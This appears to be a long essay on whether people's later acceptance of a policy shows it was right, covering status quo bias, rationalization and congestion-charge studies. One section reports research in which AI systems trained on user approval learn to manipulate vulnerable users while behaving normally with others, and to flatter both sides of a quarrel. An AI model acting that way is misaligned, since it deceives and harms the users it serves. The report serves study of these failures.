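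Suppose a factory would gain £20,000 by polluting the air of 100 residents. If the law gives the residents a right to clean air, each would want £300 to give it up, or £30,000 in total, which is more than the factory would gain. If the law gives the factory a right to pollute, each resident would pay only £100 for clean air, or £10,000 in total, which is too little to buy out the factory. The air stays clean under the first law and gets dirty under the second, and the residents' own valuations appear to support each result.

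We cannot avoid this problem by finding out what the residents would want without any law. As Sunstein points out, the law has to give the right to somebody, and only under anarchy would it not already have done so. A legislator who defends a clean air law by saying how much people now value clean air may be citing an effect of the law as a reason for it.

Some preferences do pass the test. If the factory stood to gain only £5,000, the residents would keep their air clean under the first law and buy out the factory under the second. The law would change how much they valued clean air, but not whether they valued it more than the factory's gain, so the legislator could fairly cite their preference. Where that comparison depends on the law, the legislator needs other grounds, such as asthma rates.

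### Convictions that a different upbringing would have changed

If we dismissed every attitude that a different history would have changed, we would have few left. Most people who believe in democracy would probably have been content with a king if they had been born in the twelfth century. An argument against treating later acceptance as evidence should not also rule out most of what we believe about morals and politics, and a fair amount of what we believe about physics.

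In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), G. A. Cohen discusses an example from his own career that troubled him. He studied philosophy at Oxford but could have gone to Harvard. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic-synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean ("bachelors are unmarried") from statements that are true because of how the world is ("bachelors are untidy"). He noticed that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction, while most of those at Harvard, where its leading critic W. V. Quine taught, rejected it. Cohen had arguments for his view, but he admitted that if he had gone to Harvard he would probably have found the opposing arguments more convincing.

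In *You Just Believe That Because...* (2010), Roger White argues that discoveries like this usually add little to the ordinary problem of disagreement. Cohen already knew that many able philosophers at Harvard rejected the distinction. If that was a reason for doubt, it would have been just as good a reason if he had never had the chance to study there. The thought that he could have been one of them makes the disagreement more vivid but gives him no new evidence.

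Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) offers a useful criterion for when the cause of later acceptance discredits it. On her view, learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief should make us less confident only to the extent that it gives us good independent reason to think we are mistaken. "Independent" means that we set aside the belief in question when judging whether we are mistaken. Vavova rejects the more demanding rule that we must first show, without relying on anything in dispute, that our judgment is reliable, a rule that hardly any belief would survive.

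Cohen does seem to have some independent reason for doubt. If students simply adopt their department's view, and the two departments contradict each other, then one group of students is wrong. It is hard for him to say why Oxford was the better place to learn about the distinction without assuming that the distinction is sound. The case is different for a doctor who believes that vaccines are safe but would have thought otherwise if she had grown up in a family that distrusted medicine. She can say, without assuming that vaccines are safe, that the family would have made her a worse judge of the matter by keeping her away from medical school and the results of clinical trials.

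Moral beliefs can pass this test too. Someone who believes slavery is wrong would probably have accepted it if a slaveholding family had raised them in Georgia in 1850. But their income would have depended on it, southern states suppressed abolitionist writing, and the enslaved people around them could not safely have said what they thought. These are reasons to distrust that person's judgment, whatever we think of slavery.

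If people would have accepted the opposite change, we should ask how well placed they would have been to judge it. Suppose residents of a southbound street would have been as well informed about their street as residents of the northbound one are about theirs, and would have approved of it after thinking just as carefully. Then the real residents' approval cannot show that north was the better choice. But suppose they would have approved of a southbound street only because the council had hidden the accident figures. Then their approval would have been a mistake, and it hardly counts against the judgment of residents who have seen the figures for the northbound street.

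To avoid simply assuming that the people on the other branch would have been the misinformed ones, we have to name what they would have lacked. It has to be something that would make anyone a worse judge, whichever answer they reached. Hidden accident figures would count, but a failure to see the appeal of northbound traffic would not.

### AI systems and the preferences by which they are judged

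An AI system that learns from its users' approval can be in much the same position as Rawls's psychiatrist, because it may be able to change what users want and then score well by the new standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes this problem mathematically. The usual model scores everything the system does with a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is a person's current preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action can get different scores before and after the change.

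Suppose a reader rates local news at 7 out of 10 and celebrity gossip at 2, but would rate gossip at 9 after a month of seeing little else. A news app should show local news if it goes by the reader's present preferences, but gossip if it goes by the preferences the reader would have after that month, since 9 is higher than 7. If the app could have created an equally strong taste for football, the rating of 9 would not even show that gossip was a better choice than football. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining a system's goal when preferences can change, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

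Later experiments have tested a simpler version of the problem, in which a model influences the ratings it receives. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else.

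Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) came close to running a symmetry test in *ELEPHANT*, a study of flattery by language models. They presented moral conflicts from each side, and in 48% of cases the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. In a related study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people. Flattering answers left participants surer that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel, but participants rated those answers as better. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good, since the other person in the quarrel might have been just as satisfied if they had asked.

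## Why support rises after a change

We can't observe how residents would have felt after a year with a southbound street, but knowing why they came to accept the northbound one helps us estimate whether they would have accepted that too. If they accepted the northbound street because accidents fell, they might well have rejected a southbound street on which accidents rose. But if they accepted it because few people stay angry about a traffic scheme for long, they would probably have accepted a southbound street as well.

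When people learn that a policy has good effects, they usually gain a reason to prefer it to the opposite policy, which might have had bad ones. But they also learn things that would be true of either policy. A commuter who dreaded the upheaval of a new one-way street may find after a month that it hardly affects him, and he could have found the same if the street had been made southbound instead.

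People who cannot change a situation can rationalize it, coming to feel differently about it without discovering anything new, and they can do this whichever scheme the council imposes. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, also favors whichever scheme is in place. Before a road toll starts, the money drivers will lose matters more to them than the time they will gain. Once the toll is running, abolishing it would mean losing the time and gaining the money, so the time matters more. The same driver can therefore oppose both introducing the toll and abolishing it.

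Habit can slowly produce a status quo effect, as people find new routes and stop thinking about the old ones. Anger about how the government made the decision may also fade as newspapers move on to other subjects.

These causes lead us to expect different things if the government later reverses the policy.

| Cause of acceptance | Would it work equally for the opposite change? | What we would expect after a reversal |
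|---|---|---|
| Learning that the effects are good | No, unless the opposite has equally good effects | People go on wanting the policy back |
| Learning that the upheaval is small | Mostly | People find that the reversal is easy too |
| Rationalization | Mostly, if people are equally stuck with it | People warm to the reversal once it is certain |
| Loss aversion | Yes, if the losses are of similar size | People object until the new situation seems normal |
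| Habit | Yes, if new routines are as easy to form | People object until they have formed new routines |
| Fading anger | Yes, if the opposite would have caused similar anger | Some people get angry, and this fades too |

### Warming to what is certain

If rationalization helps people live with what they cannot change, it should be stronger when they are sure they cannot change it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tested this on 76 students. All of them read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety, and some read nothing more. Others also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

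Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than those who had read only about safety, while students who thought it was merely likely viewed them less favourably. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Psychologists call this hostile response reactance, in which people value a freedom more when someone threatens it. Only students who drove often, and so had more to lose, showed these effects.

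The students might have learned something from the news, by reasoning that a law certain to pass must be a good one. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans about using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about a ban in India, so both groups could learn equally much about the merits of a ban, but it would affect only the first group. When the ban was certain, the United States group rated phoning while driving as less important to them than the India group did. When there was even a small chance that officials would reject the ban, the United States group rated it as more important than the India group did.

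This suggests that people can warm to a restriction without learning anything in its favour. If so, they would probably warm to many of the alternatives too. But nobody in these experiments had lived under the new law, and the groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first experiment and 32 in the second. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that certainty would reconcile people to everything, and give the example of the American government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages from now on.

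In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) later looked for the same effect in real events by comparing people's responses in the days before and after a change took effect. People have little time in a few days to see how a policy works or to form new habits, so a sudden rise in support then is more likely to come from rationalization.

One of the changes was San Francisco's ban on the sale of plastic water bottles. People who answered after it took effect saw it as less inconvenient and less of a threat to their rights than those who answered the day before. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that the sample was 29 people before the ban and 50 the following week, all recruited through Facebook. Even a random sample of 29 people would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Laurin's study is best treated as a reason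 to run larger ones.

The next study concerned Ontario's 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on the patios of bars and restaurants. Smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in these places, then answered the same question again later. The 127 who answered again two days before the ban gave much the same estimates as before. The 121 who answered again two days after it gave lower estimates than before. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories to make the law less upsetting. This explanation is plausible, but the result is indirect evidence of acceptance, because a smoker can play down how much a ban affects her and still object to it.

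The largest study surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in the week before his first inauguration and in the three days after it. It was the only study that Laurin preregistered, meaning she recorded the design and planned analysis in advance. After the inauguration, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump as to have become more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this pattern held even among people who had preferred another candidate, people who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony, and people who said they had learned nothing new about him.

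Laurin attributes the change to "psychological realness", the sense that the presidency had become part of people's lives. People for whom it felt more real after the ceremony tended to view it more favourably. But the ratio of nearly two to one only compares how many people moved in each direction. It doesn't measure how far they moved, so someone who loathed Trump could go up slightly on the scale and still loathe him.

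### Did anyone test the opposite outcome?

Each of Laurin's field studies followed a single change. Laurin could measure reactions to Donald Trump's inauguration and to San Francisco's restrictions on bottled water, but not to an inauguration of Hillary Clinton or a rule requiring bottled water. The argument that people would have accepted the opposite change too therefore relies on the mechanism, rationalization, which seems to work the same way whatever the change.

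Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) came closer to testing both directions in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*. Before the 2000 presidential election, they gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different impressions of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win, and asked how desirable each result would be. In this and a further study, people found an outcome more desirable when they thought it was more likely, if they had some stake in it.

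This is good evidence that people can rationalize in favour of either of two rivals, but weaker evidence that they would accept both. Neither man had taken office, and a Democrat who dislikes Bush a little less has not accepted him. If rationalization makes people like both options more by the same amount, they will still prefer the one they liked better beforehand.

Opposite changes may also give different people something to rationalize. Ontario's smokers had to adjust to the ban, but if the province had allowed smoking in more places, non-smokers would have had to adjust instead. So even if rationalization works the same way in everyone, it may not lead any one group to accept both a change and its opposite.

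Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, explain the fall in opposition differently. They analysed survey data from 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with another 4,629. They found more reactance to policies that change the rules for everyone, such as car bans and vaccination mandates, when governments were still planning them than when the policies were already in force.

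Their explanation is that people's attention shifts. Before a policy starts, people think mainly about what they personally will lose in the transition and less about what society will gain. Once it is in force, they think less about those losses. In the experiments that support this, the prominence of personal losses helped to account statistically for the fall in reactance, and drawing attention to the benefits for society reduced reactance to a policy that had not yet started.

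Granulo and colleagues compared policies before and after they took effect, not with their opposites. Their mechanism looks only partly symmetrical. Almost any change means a loss for someone, and people may stop dwelling on that loss whichever way the change went. But they can turn their attention to what society has gained only if there is a gain to notice. Residents may come to appreciate the cleaner air on a street closed to cars, but if the council reopened it, they would have to find some other benefit. Reduced reactance also shows only that people object less, which is the weakest form of acceptance.

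### Stockholm's congestion charge

Congestion charges let us follow the causes of acceptance over years. In Stockholm, drivers pay each time they cross a ring around the inner city on a weekday. The charge began as a trial in January 2006, and was originally one or two euros depending on the time of day. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, analysed six surveys that asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The figures exclude undecided respondents.

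| Survey | Share who would vote for the charge | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% | The government is planning a trial |
| 2005 | 34% | The trial is about to start |
| April 2006 | 53% | Drivers have paid for four months |
| December 2007 | 65% | The charge has become permanent |
| 2010 | 67% | The charge remains in force |
| 2011 | 68% | The charge remains in force |

Seeing the charge work does not seem to fully explain why more people came to support it. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%, but Eliasson found that residents' beliefs about the effects had changed surprisingly little. Belief in the benefits rose somewhat when the trial began, then stayed level through 2007 while support rose another 12 points. By 2010, belief had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, but support had not fallen.

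A small change in beliefs cannot explain such a large rise in support. Suppose half of all residents believe the charge reduces congestion, and 60% of them support it, compared with 20% of the other half. Overall support is then 40%. If the believers grow from 50% to 60% of the population, overall support rises only to 44%. Eliasson did a more detailed version of this calculation, with 12 groups defined by what people believed and how much they paid. He kept support within each group at its 2004 level and let the group sizes change. This accounted for only a small part of the rise.

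Most of the rise took place within the groups. Support more than tripled from its lowest point among people who believed the charge had no effect on congestion. It rose from 35% to 77% among those who saw some benefits, and from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid often. The first of these increases fits poorly with Schuitema's prediction that a trial without visible benefits would reduce acceptance, although people who saw no benefits themselves lived in a city where many others did.

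Eliasson's method cannot rule out learning altogether. The six surveys did not follow the same people over time, so those who saw no effect in 2011 may not be the people who had expected none in 2005. Some people may have become supporters when the roads cleared in 2006 and kept that opinion after forgetting how bad the traffic had been. Eliasson notes that in any year 20% to 25% of workers start a new job and 15% to 20% of the population move home, so fewer and fewer people can compare their journey with what it was before. People may also have raised their standard for what counts as "large" benefits.

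There are also signs of habit and fading anger. The changes drivers reported in their own travel add up to a reduction of 5% to 10%, but private car trips across the ring fell by about 30%, so drivers seem not to have noticed most of the adjustment they made. The share of residents who said they would certainly vote no fell from 46% in 2005 to 16% in 2007, and the share who were undecided roughly doubled.

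Part of the anger was about a broken promise. Stockholm's mayor had pledged not to introduce road tolls, but the Green Party then demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. If support had only recovered from that quarrel, we might expect it to have returned to its 2004 level of 43%. It rose much higher, but 43% may be too low a baseline because the quarrel had already started by 2004.

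People did not reliably remember changing their minds. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In late 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006, even though the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points. Researchers who relied on supporters to recall their past opposition would have badly underestimated the shift.

The referendum offers a small test of whether the charge was popular merely because it was in force. The city switched the charge off before the vote in September 2006, yet 53% voted to keep it, the same share as in the April survey. If support had come from a status quo effect that depended on the charge being in operation, it should have fallen. But voters may have thought of the charge as suspended, not abolished. The April survey also covered the wider county, where support was usually about three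 points lower than in the city, so the equal shares may hide a small drop.

### Reframing

Eliasson's preferred explanation is that the meaning of the charge changed. He draws on research suggesting that people with no firm opinion on a new issue borrow one from an issue they know better. Few people have feelings about the efficient use of road space, but many do about the environment, taxes or the freedom to drive. During the debate, environmentalists presented the charge as a way to protect the city from cars, and opponents presented it as an unfair tax. Support fell most among people who did not expect to pay, perhaps because the anti-car rhetoric had put some of them off.

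After the referendum, parties that had opposed the charge agreed to bring it back and spend the revenue on a new motorway bypass. Eliasson suggests that this reassured drivers that there was nothing wrong with driving and turned a moral dispute into a technical matter, though he admits that no single explanation is conclusive.

Some of this reframing could equally have helped the opposite decision. If 53% had voted to scrap Stockholm's congestion charge, that result would have had the same democratic legitimacy, and the charge's supporters might have dropped the subject. But the charge also helped the city secure an infrastructure package worth around 10 billion euros. Residents who came to support the charge for that reason were responding to a benefit that abolition would not have brought. It is therefore hard to tell whether reframing would have helped either decision without knowing what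 the new frame was and whether it was accurate.

### Gothenburg before and after

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) used postal surveys to separate the possible causes of the change in attitudes. They surveyed 1,582 people two months before the charge began and 1,426 others ten months after it began. Support, again leaving out the undecided, rose from 33% to 50%.

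Their questionnaires covered people's beliefs about the charge, what they paid or expected to pay, and their views on related subjects such as taxes and the environment. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each of these influenced a person's vote. They could then calculate how much of the rise in support came from changes in, say, the fear of crowded buses. They also checked whether the strength of each influence had changed. If politicians had persuaded people to see the charge as a green measure rather than a tax, for example, people's views on the environment should have mattered more to their vote in 2013 and their views on tax less.

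Franklin, Eliasson and colleagues (2016), in *Scandinavian Toll Cordons' Effects*, summarize the results.

| Possible cause | What the researchers found | Share of the rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits larger than expected | Belief in good effects fell | None |
| Drawbacks smaller than feared | Belief in bad effects fell too | At most 9% |
| Better public transport, partly funded by the charge | It made almost no difference | 2% |
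| Changes in related attitudes | Views on related issues shifted slightly | About 11% |
| Reframing | Each attitude influenced votes as before | No sign within a year |
| Loss aversion | Support rose about equally whatever people paid | No sign |
| Status quo effect | This is what the other causes left unexplained | More than two thirds |

The finding about benefits is the most secure, because unexpectedly good effects cannot have won people over if people believed in those effects less than before. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) adds that attitudes improved both among people who changed how they travelled and among those who kept driving and paid.

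The evidence for the status quo effect is weaker, because the researchers did not measure it directly. They inferred it from the part of the shift that the questionnaires did not explain, which could also include the effects of fading anger, friendlier press coverage and a willingness to respect a decision the city had already made. Only about 40% of recipients returned their questionnaires, and different people answered each time, so some of the shift could come from who replied. Experiments that vary only which option they describe as already in force avoid some of these problems.

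The 9% figure for smaller drawbacks is uncertain for another reason. Börjesson told KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, that there is a "feedback loop" between people's attitudes to the charge and their beliefs about its effects. Someone who comes to like the charge for other reasons may then decide it does little harm. The researchers therefore treat 9% as an upper limit.

If we accept their estimate, we can work out how popular the charge would have been without the advantage of being in force. If 12 of the 17 points came from the status quo effect, and that effect adds six points to support for whichever option is in force, then support for the charge in a neutral setting would have been 39% in 2012 (33 + 6) and 44% in 2013 (50 − 6). Residents would have leaned against the charge in both years, although a supporter could truthfully have said that it was rapidly gaining acceptance.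 As in the street example, this result assumes that being in force helps both options equally.

Eliasson asks, without answering, whether it is ethical to advise politicians to introduce a policy against voters' wishes on the grounds that voters will like it later. His and his colleagues' findings make the question more pressing, because if most of the later support is a status quo effect, the same advice could be given to a politician who wanted to abolish the charge.

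### Comparing cities with and without charges

Comparing cities is another way to estimate the effect of living with a charge. For *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability*, Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues (2014) ran almost the same survey in three cities in 2011. Among respondents who were not undecided, 68% supported a charge in Stockholm, which had one, compared with 36% in Helsinki and 32% in Lyon, which did not. Before Stockholm's trial, support there had been similar to that in the other two cities.

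Residents of the three cities differed in how much they drove and in their views on taxes and the environment, but these differences did not explain the gap. Adjusted for these differences, the estimated odds of a more favourable answer were about a third as high in Helsinki as in Stockholm, and a quarter as high in Lyon. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that experience of a charge was the most important factor.

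However, the question differed slightly between cities. People in Helsinki and Lyon considered a referendum on introducing a charge, while people in Stockholm considered one on abolishing theirs. Anyone who tends to vote against change would therefore have counted as an opponent in Helsinki and a supporter in Stockholm. We can learn little from this status quo effect about whether living with the charge had made anyone like it.

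Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, combined these surveys with the two from Gothenburg. They assumed that people's underlying attitudes to the environment, taxation, equality and the use of prices to ration scarce things help to explain their votes. In their model, these four attitudes and how often a person pays the charge add up to a hidden score. Cut-off points on the scale determine whether the person answers "certainly no", "probably no", "undecided" or one of the two kinds of yes.

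In Gothenburg, attitudes influenced people's votes in much the same way before and after the charge began, but the cut-off points between answers all moved. Someone whose score would have produced a "probably no" in 2012 might therefore have been undecided in 2013, with the same values and payments. Hess and Börjesson call this "status quo acceptance" and see no sign that the charge had become linked to different values.

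That is useful evidence against reframing, at least within the first year. It is weaker evidence against learning, because the part of the model that explains votes does not include people's beliefs about the effects of the charge. If drivers had approved because the roads were clearer, the cut-off points would have moved in the same way. To rule that out, we have to rely on Börjesson and colleagues' finding that belief in the benefits fell.

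Comparisons between cities can also exaggerate acceptance if they include only cities where a charge is still running. They would miss cases like Lyon, which had a toll on a new stretch of its ring road in 1997. The authorities rearranged access to parallel roads so that more drivers would have to use the toll road. Drivers boycotted it, demonstrated every week and sometimes wrecked the toll barriers. The city eventually took over the road from the private operator and cut the toll drastically.

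### When support falls again

Even a charge that people have accepted for years can lose support. In 2016, Stockholm raised the peak charge for crossing the ring from 2 to 3.50 euros and began charging on the Essinge bypass, which had been free. Börjesson (2017), in *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges*, reports that support for the system then declined. Gothenburg raised its peak charge in 2015, and support fell there too. In a referendum in September 2014, 57% of Gothenburg's voters had already opposed the charge, but politicians kept it.

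Börjesson suggests several reasons for the declines. People may have lost trust in the politicians responsible, and the changes had little effect on traffic. Stockholm's peak traffic across the ring fell by only 5% after the increase, since the drivers most sensitive to price had already stopped coming. Politicians also planned to spend revenue on rail projects that offered poor value for money, and the charge was starting to look like just another tax.

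Yet support for charging on the Essinge bypass rose from 47% in 2013 to 53% in 2016. This new part of the system may have benefited from a status quo effect while the system as a whole became less popular. If so, the effect is real, but other considerations can outweigh it.

This weakens the claim that people would accept any charge they had to live with. If residents turn against a charge when it costs more and achieves less, their false acceptance rate is below 1, and their earlier support was some evidence that the original scheme was tolerable. We cannot tell how strong that evidence was, because the revision changed the price, the area and the politics at once.

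Support has also fallen where the toll had not changed. In Bergen, Oslo and Trondheim, opposition shrank once tolls were in place, but Franklin and colleagues note that it grew again when politicians began to discuss whether to continue them. Drivers had presumably learned nothing new about the traffic. They may have expected the tolls to end once the roads were paid for, and felt cheated. But the speed-limit experiment would also lead us to expect renewed opposition, because people are no longer stuck with a toll that might end.

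## Survey experiments and simulated respondents

In Gothenburg, researchers had to infer the status quo effect from the rise in support that they couldn't explain with their questionnaire data. In a survey experiment, researchers can measure the effect more directly because they decide which option people believe is in force.

Suppose we describe a street to 2,000 people who have never seen it. We tell a random half that it runs north and that the council is considering southbound traffic. We tell the other half the reverse. Everyone reads the same facts about noise and journey times and judges both directions. Because we assigned the versions at random, the two groups should have had similar tastes beforehand. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be which direction we described as the current one.

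Suppose the answers match the earlier street example, with 70% of the first group preferring northbound but only 40% of the second. The label has then moved support for northbound by 30 points, and the acceptance rates are 70% for northbound and 60% for southbound. We can't infer from the size of the label's effect whether people would accept both directions equally, because the effect can be large when the two acceptance rates are equal, or zero when they are far apart.

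We can also add a neutral group and tell its members that the street is new and the council has to pick a direction. If 60% of them prefer northbound, being in force adds 10 points to support for northbound traffic (from 60% to 70%) and 20 points to support for southbound (from 40% to 60%). Without this group, we would have to assume that both directions gain equally and use the midpoint, 55%, as the neutral level of support for northbound.

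### Jobs, bids and car colours

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, ran the first well-known experiments of this kind on 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. Each student saw one version of each question. In one question, they chose between jobs at two colleges, one of which was described as their current employer. When that was the East Coast college, 80% chose to stay, compared with 79% when it was the West Coast college.

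That is almost perfect two-way acceptance, but the students were not indifferent. When they had neither job yet, 74% chose the East Coast. Already having the job therefore added 6 points to support for the East Coast job and 53 points to support for the West Coast one. The midpoint of the two results would have put support for the East Coast at about 50%, hiding a strong preference. So we may still learn something about an option's merits from people's choices in a neutral setting, even when we can learn nothing from their acceptance of it.

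The figures are imprecise because only 20 to 38 students saw each version. This is also the most extreme of the twelve pairs of options that Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested. In the other eleven, the midpoint was within 15 points of the neutral result.

Other questions did not produce two-way acceptance, although labelling an option as already in place still affected choices. When students chose between bids of $115,000 and $125,000, 95% chose the lower bid if it had that label, and 72% chose it if the higher bid did.

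Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarized their results in two equations, with support in percentage points:

- Support for an option in force = 17 + 0.83 × its neutral support
- Support for an option not in force = 0.83 × its neutral support

With two options, an even split in the neutral setting becomes roughly 59% to 41% in favour of whichever is in force. The equations also imply that a majority would back whichever option is in force when neutral support for each is between about 40% and 60%. On these figures, the status quo effect can reverse a narrow majority but not a large one. An option with 75% neutral support, for example, would keep a majority of 62% even if its rival were in force.

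Students also showed limited deference to the status quo when they could choose an amount. They divided water between a town and nearby farmers during a drought, after reading that a previous official had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. Their average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. If they had all kept the previous allocation, the highest and lowest averages would have differed by 200,000 acre-feet, but they differed by only about 47,000.

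*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered replication, put four of the original questions to two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. It found a status quo effect in the questions about jobs, investments and a road safety budget, but little or none when people chose the colour of a new car. It also estimated that the original experiments had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. Because the replication offered four options at a time, it showed that options gain support from being in force, but not whether two rival options end up with equal support.

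Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car question differed because changing the colour only requires telling the dealer, whereas changing jobs can mean moving house and making new friends. If so, some of the effect in the job question was a reasonable response to the trouble of switching. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out this explanation in their investment question by saying that taxes and broker's fees would be insignificant, and the replication still found an effect there.

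*Loss Aversion and Status Quo Label Bias* (Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel, 2010) found that labelling a policy the status quo made it more attractive, and that people's aversion to what they might lose if another policy replaced it predicted the size of the increase. This fits the lopsided job result, because two rival policies may involve different losses and so gain different amounts from the label. It does not show whether rivals end up equally attractive, since a policy with better features can stay ahead when the label boosts both.

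### A town for cyclists, existing or planned

*Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (Andersson, Timmons and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute on a policy much closer to the one-way street. Participants were asked to imagine a town whose main street has one lane for cars, a cycle lane on each side and wide pavements. Some read that the town already had this layout and others that it was a proposal. Everyone rated the layout from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like).

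In the first experiment, with 800 people, the average rating was 5.47 for the existing layout and 4.68 for the planned one. Fewer than 10% rated the existing layout below the middle of the scale, compared with almost 25% for the planned one. Three further experiments, with 400, 1,521 and 3,017 people, found similar gaps. In the first one, the label mattered about twice as much as whether the respondent drove.

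Andersson and colleagues tested only half of the swapped design, because nobody rated a cycling town that planned to bring back two-way traffic and car parking. We therefore know that people accept the cycling layout more readily when it already exists, but not whether a car-centred layout would gain as much, or whether people would accept both equally.

The two descriptions also differed in more than timing. The planned version said that car parking spaces outside shops would become bike parking, while the version describing the existing layout mentioned the bike parking but not the car parking it had replaced. Some people may have disliked the plan because they had just read about a loss that the other group wasn't told about. A stricter test would have described the old parking spaces to both groups.

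Andersson and colleagues explain the gap by the order in which people think of advantages and disadvantages. In the third experiment, they asked people to list their thoughts after rating the layout. Of those who had read about the existing layout, 79% listed only positive thoughts or did not put the negative ones first, compared with 56% of those who had read about the plan. In the first experiment, people judging the plan were more likely to ask about effects on local businesses (70% against 55%) and less likely to ask about health (19% against 29%).

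If this explanation is right, people judging a plan to restore the car lanes should also think first of what could go wrong. However, people may have listed thoughts that justified the rating they had just given. Andersson and colleagues also measured each person's loss aversion and found that the gap was no larger among the more loss-averse. That fits poorly with Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel's explanation, though a general personality questionnaire may not capture how much someone minds losing a particular parking space.

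Rewording the plan did little to close the gap. Saying that the council had consulted local people made no detectable difference. Presenting the plan as a return to how the town used to be narrowed the gap slightly, by about a fifth at most.

### Voting to grant a right or to take it away

Barber, Gordon and colleagues come closer to a complete test in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, because they reversed what respondents were told about the current law and included a neutral question. They asked Americans how they would vote on five rights. Some read that state law did not grant the right and voted on whether to introduce it. Others read that the law did grant it and voted on whether to abolish it. A third group answered a question that did not mention the current law. This table shows the share who favoured the right in each version, according to the experiment's online appendix.

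| Right | Not in force | Neutral question | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| High-stakes gambling on tribal land | 71% | 77% | 84% |
| Medical marijuana | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Voting by people under guardianship because of mental illness | 39% | 59% | 58% |

The table leaves out same-day voter registration, because one of its figures does not fit the overall average and is probably a misprint.

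Same-sex marriage shows how two-way acceptance can fail. When the question described it as legal, 82% voted to keep it legal, but when the question described it as not legal, only 17% voted to keep it that way. People strongly favoured legal same-sex marriage in both cases, and the stated law had no visible effect. The sample was younger and more liberal than the country, so national support was probably lower, but this cannot easily explain why the stated law made no difference.

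Opinion on gambling shifted by 13 points with the label, but respondents still leaned towards allowing it. The neutral figure of 77% is almost exactly halfway between the other two, as we would expect if being in force increased support for each side equally. The marijuana result is odder, because support was higher in the neutral version than in either of the others.

On voting by people under guardianship, a majority backed whichever law they were told was in force. When told that the law barred these people from voting, 61% would have kept the ban, and when told that it allowed them to vote, 58% would have kept the right. In the neutral group, 59% favoured the right, but this is not a reliable baseline because the neutral question not only left out the current law but also referred to "mental illness" instead of "severe mental illness".

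Barber and colleagues estimated the status quo effect at 5 to 8 percentage points across all five rights and found it was largest among the least informed. Robinson and Warshaw (2023), in *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, tested similar wordings on Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks for gun buyers and marijuana. They concluded that status quo bias probably explains part of the difference between polls and referendum results, but that the effect doesn't always go in the predicted direction.

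### No significant difference does not mean equal

The difference between the 61% and the 58% could easily be due to chance, but that does not show that people accepted the two guardianship laws equally.

Suppose 1,000 people judge the northbound street when it is in force and 70% accept it, while another 1,000 judge the southbound street when that is in force and 67% accept it. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to the next, is

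√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side of the observed 3 points, from about −1 to 7. Zero is inside it, so the difference is not statistically significant. But so is 7, which might well matter to the council.

With small samples, it is easy to mistake a non-significant difference for equality. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's job question, the acceptance rates of 80% and 79% look almost the same, but with 20 and 38 students the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −21 to 23 points. If we treated every non-significant difference as equality, critics could support the symmetry objection by surveying fewer people.

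An equivalence test avoids this by asking whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Researchers do it in three steps.

1. They choose a margin, say 5 points, and agree to treat any smaller difference as negligible.
2. They test whether they can reject a difference of 5 points or more in favour of northbound, and whether they can reject one of 5 points or more in favour of southbound.
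3. They conclude that acceptance is equivalent only if they can reject both.

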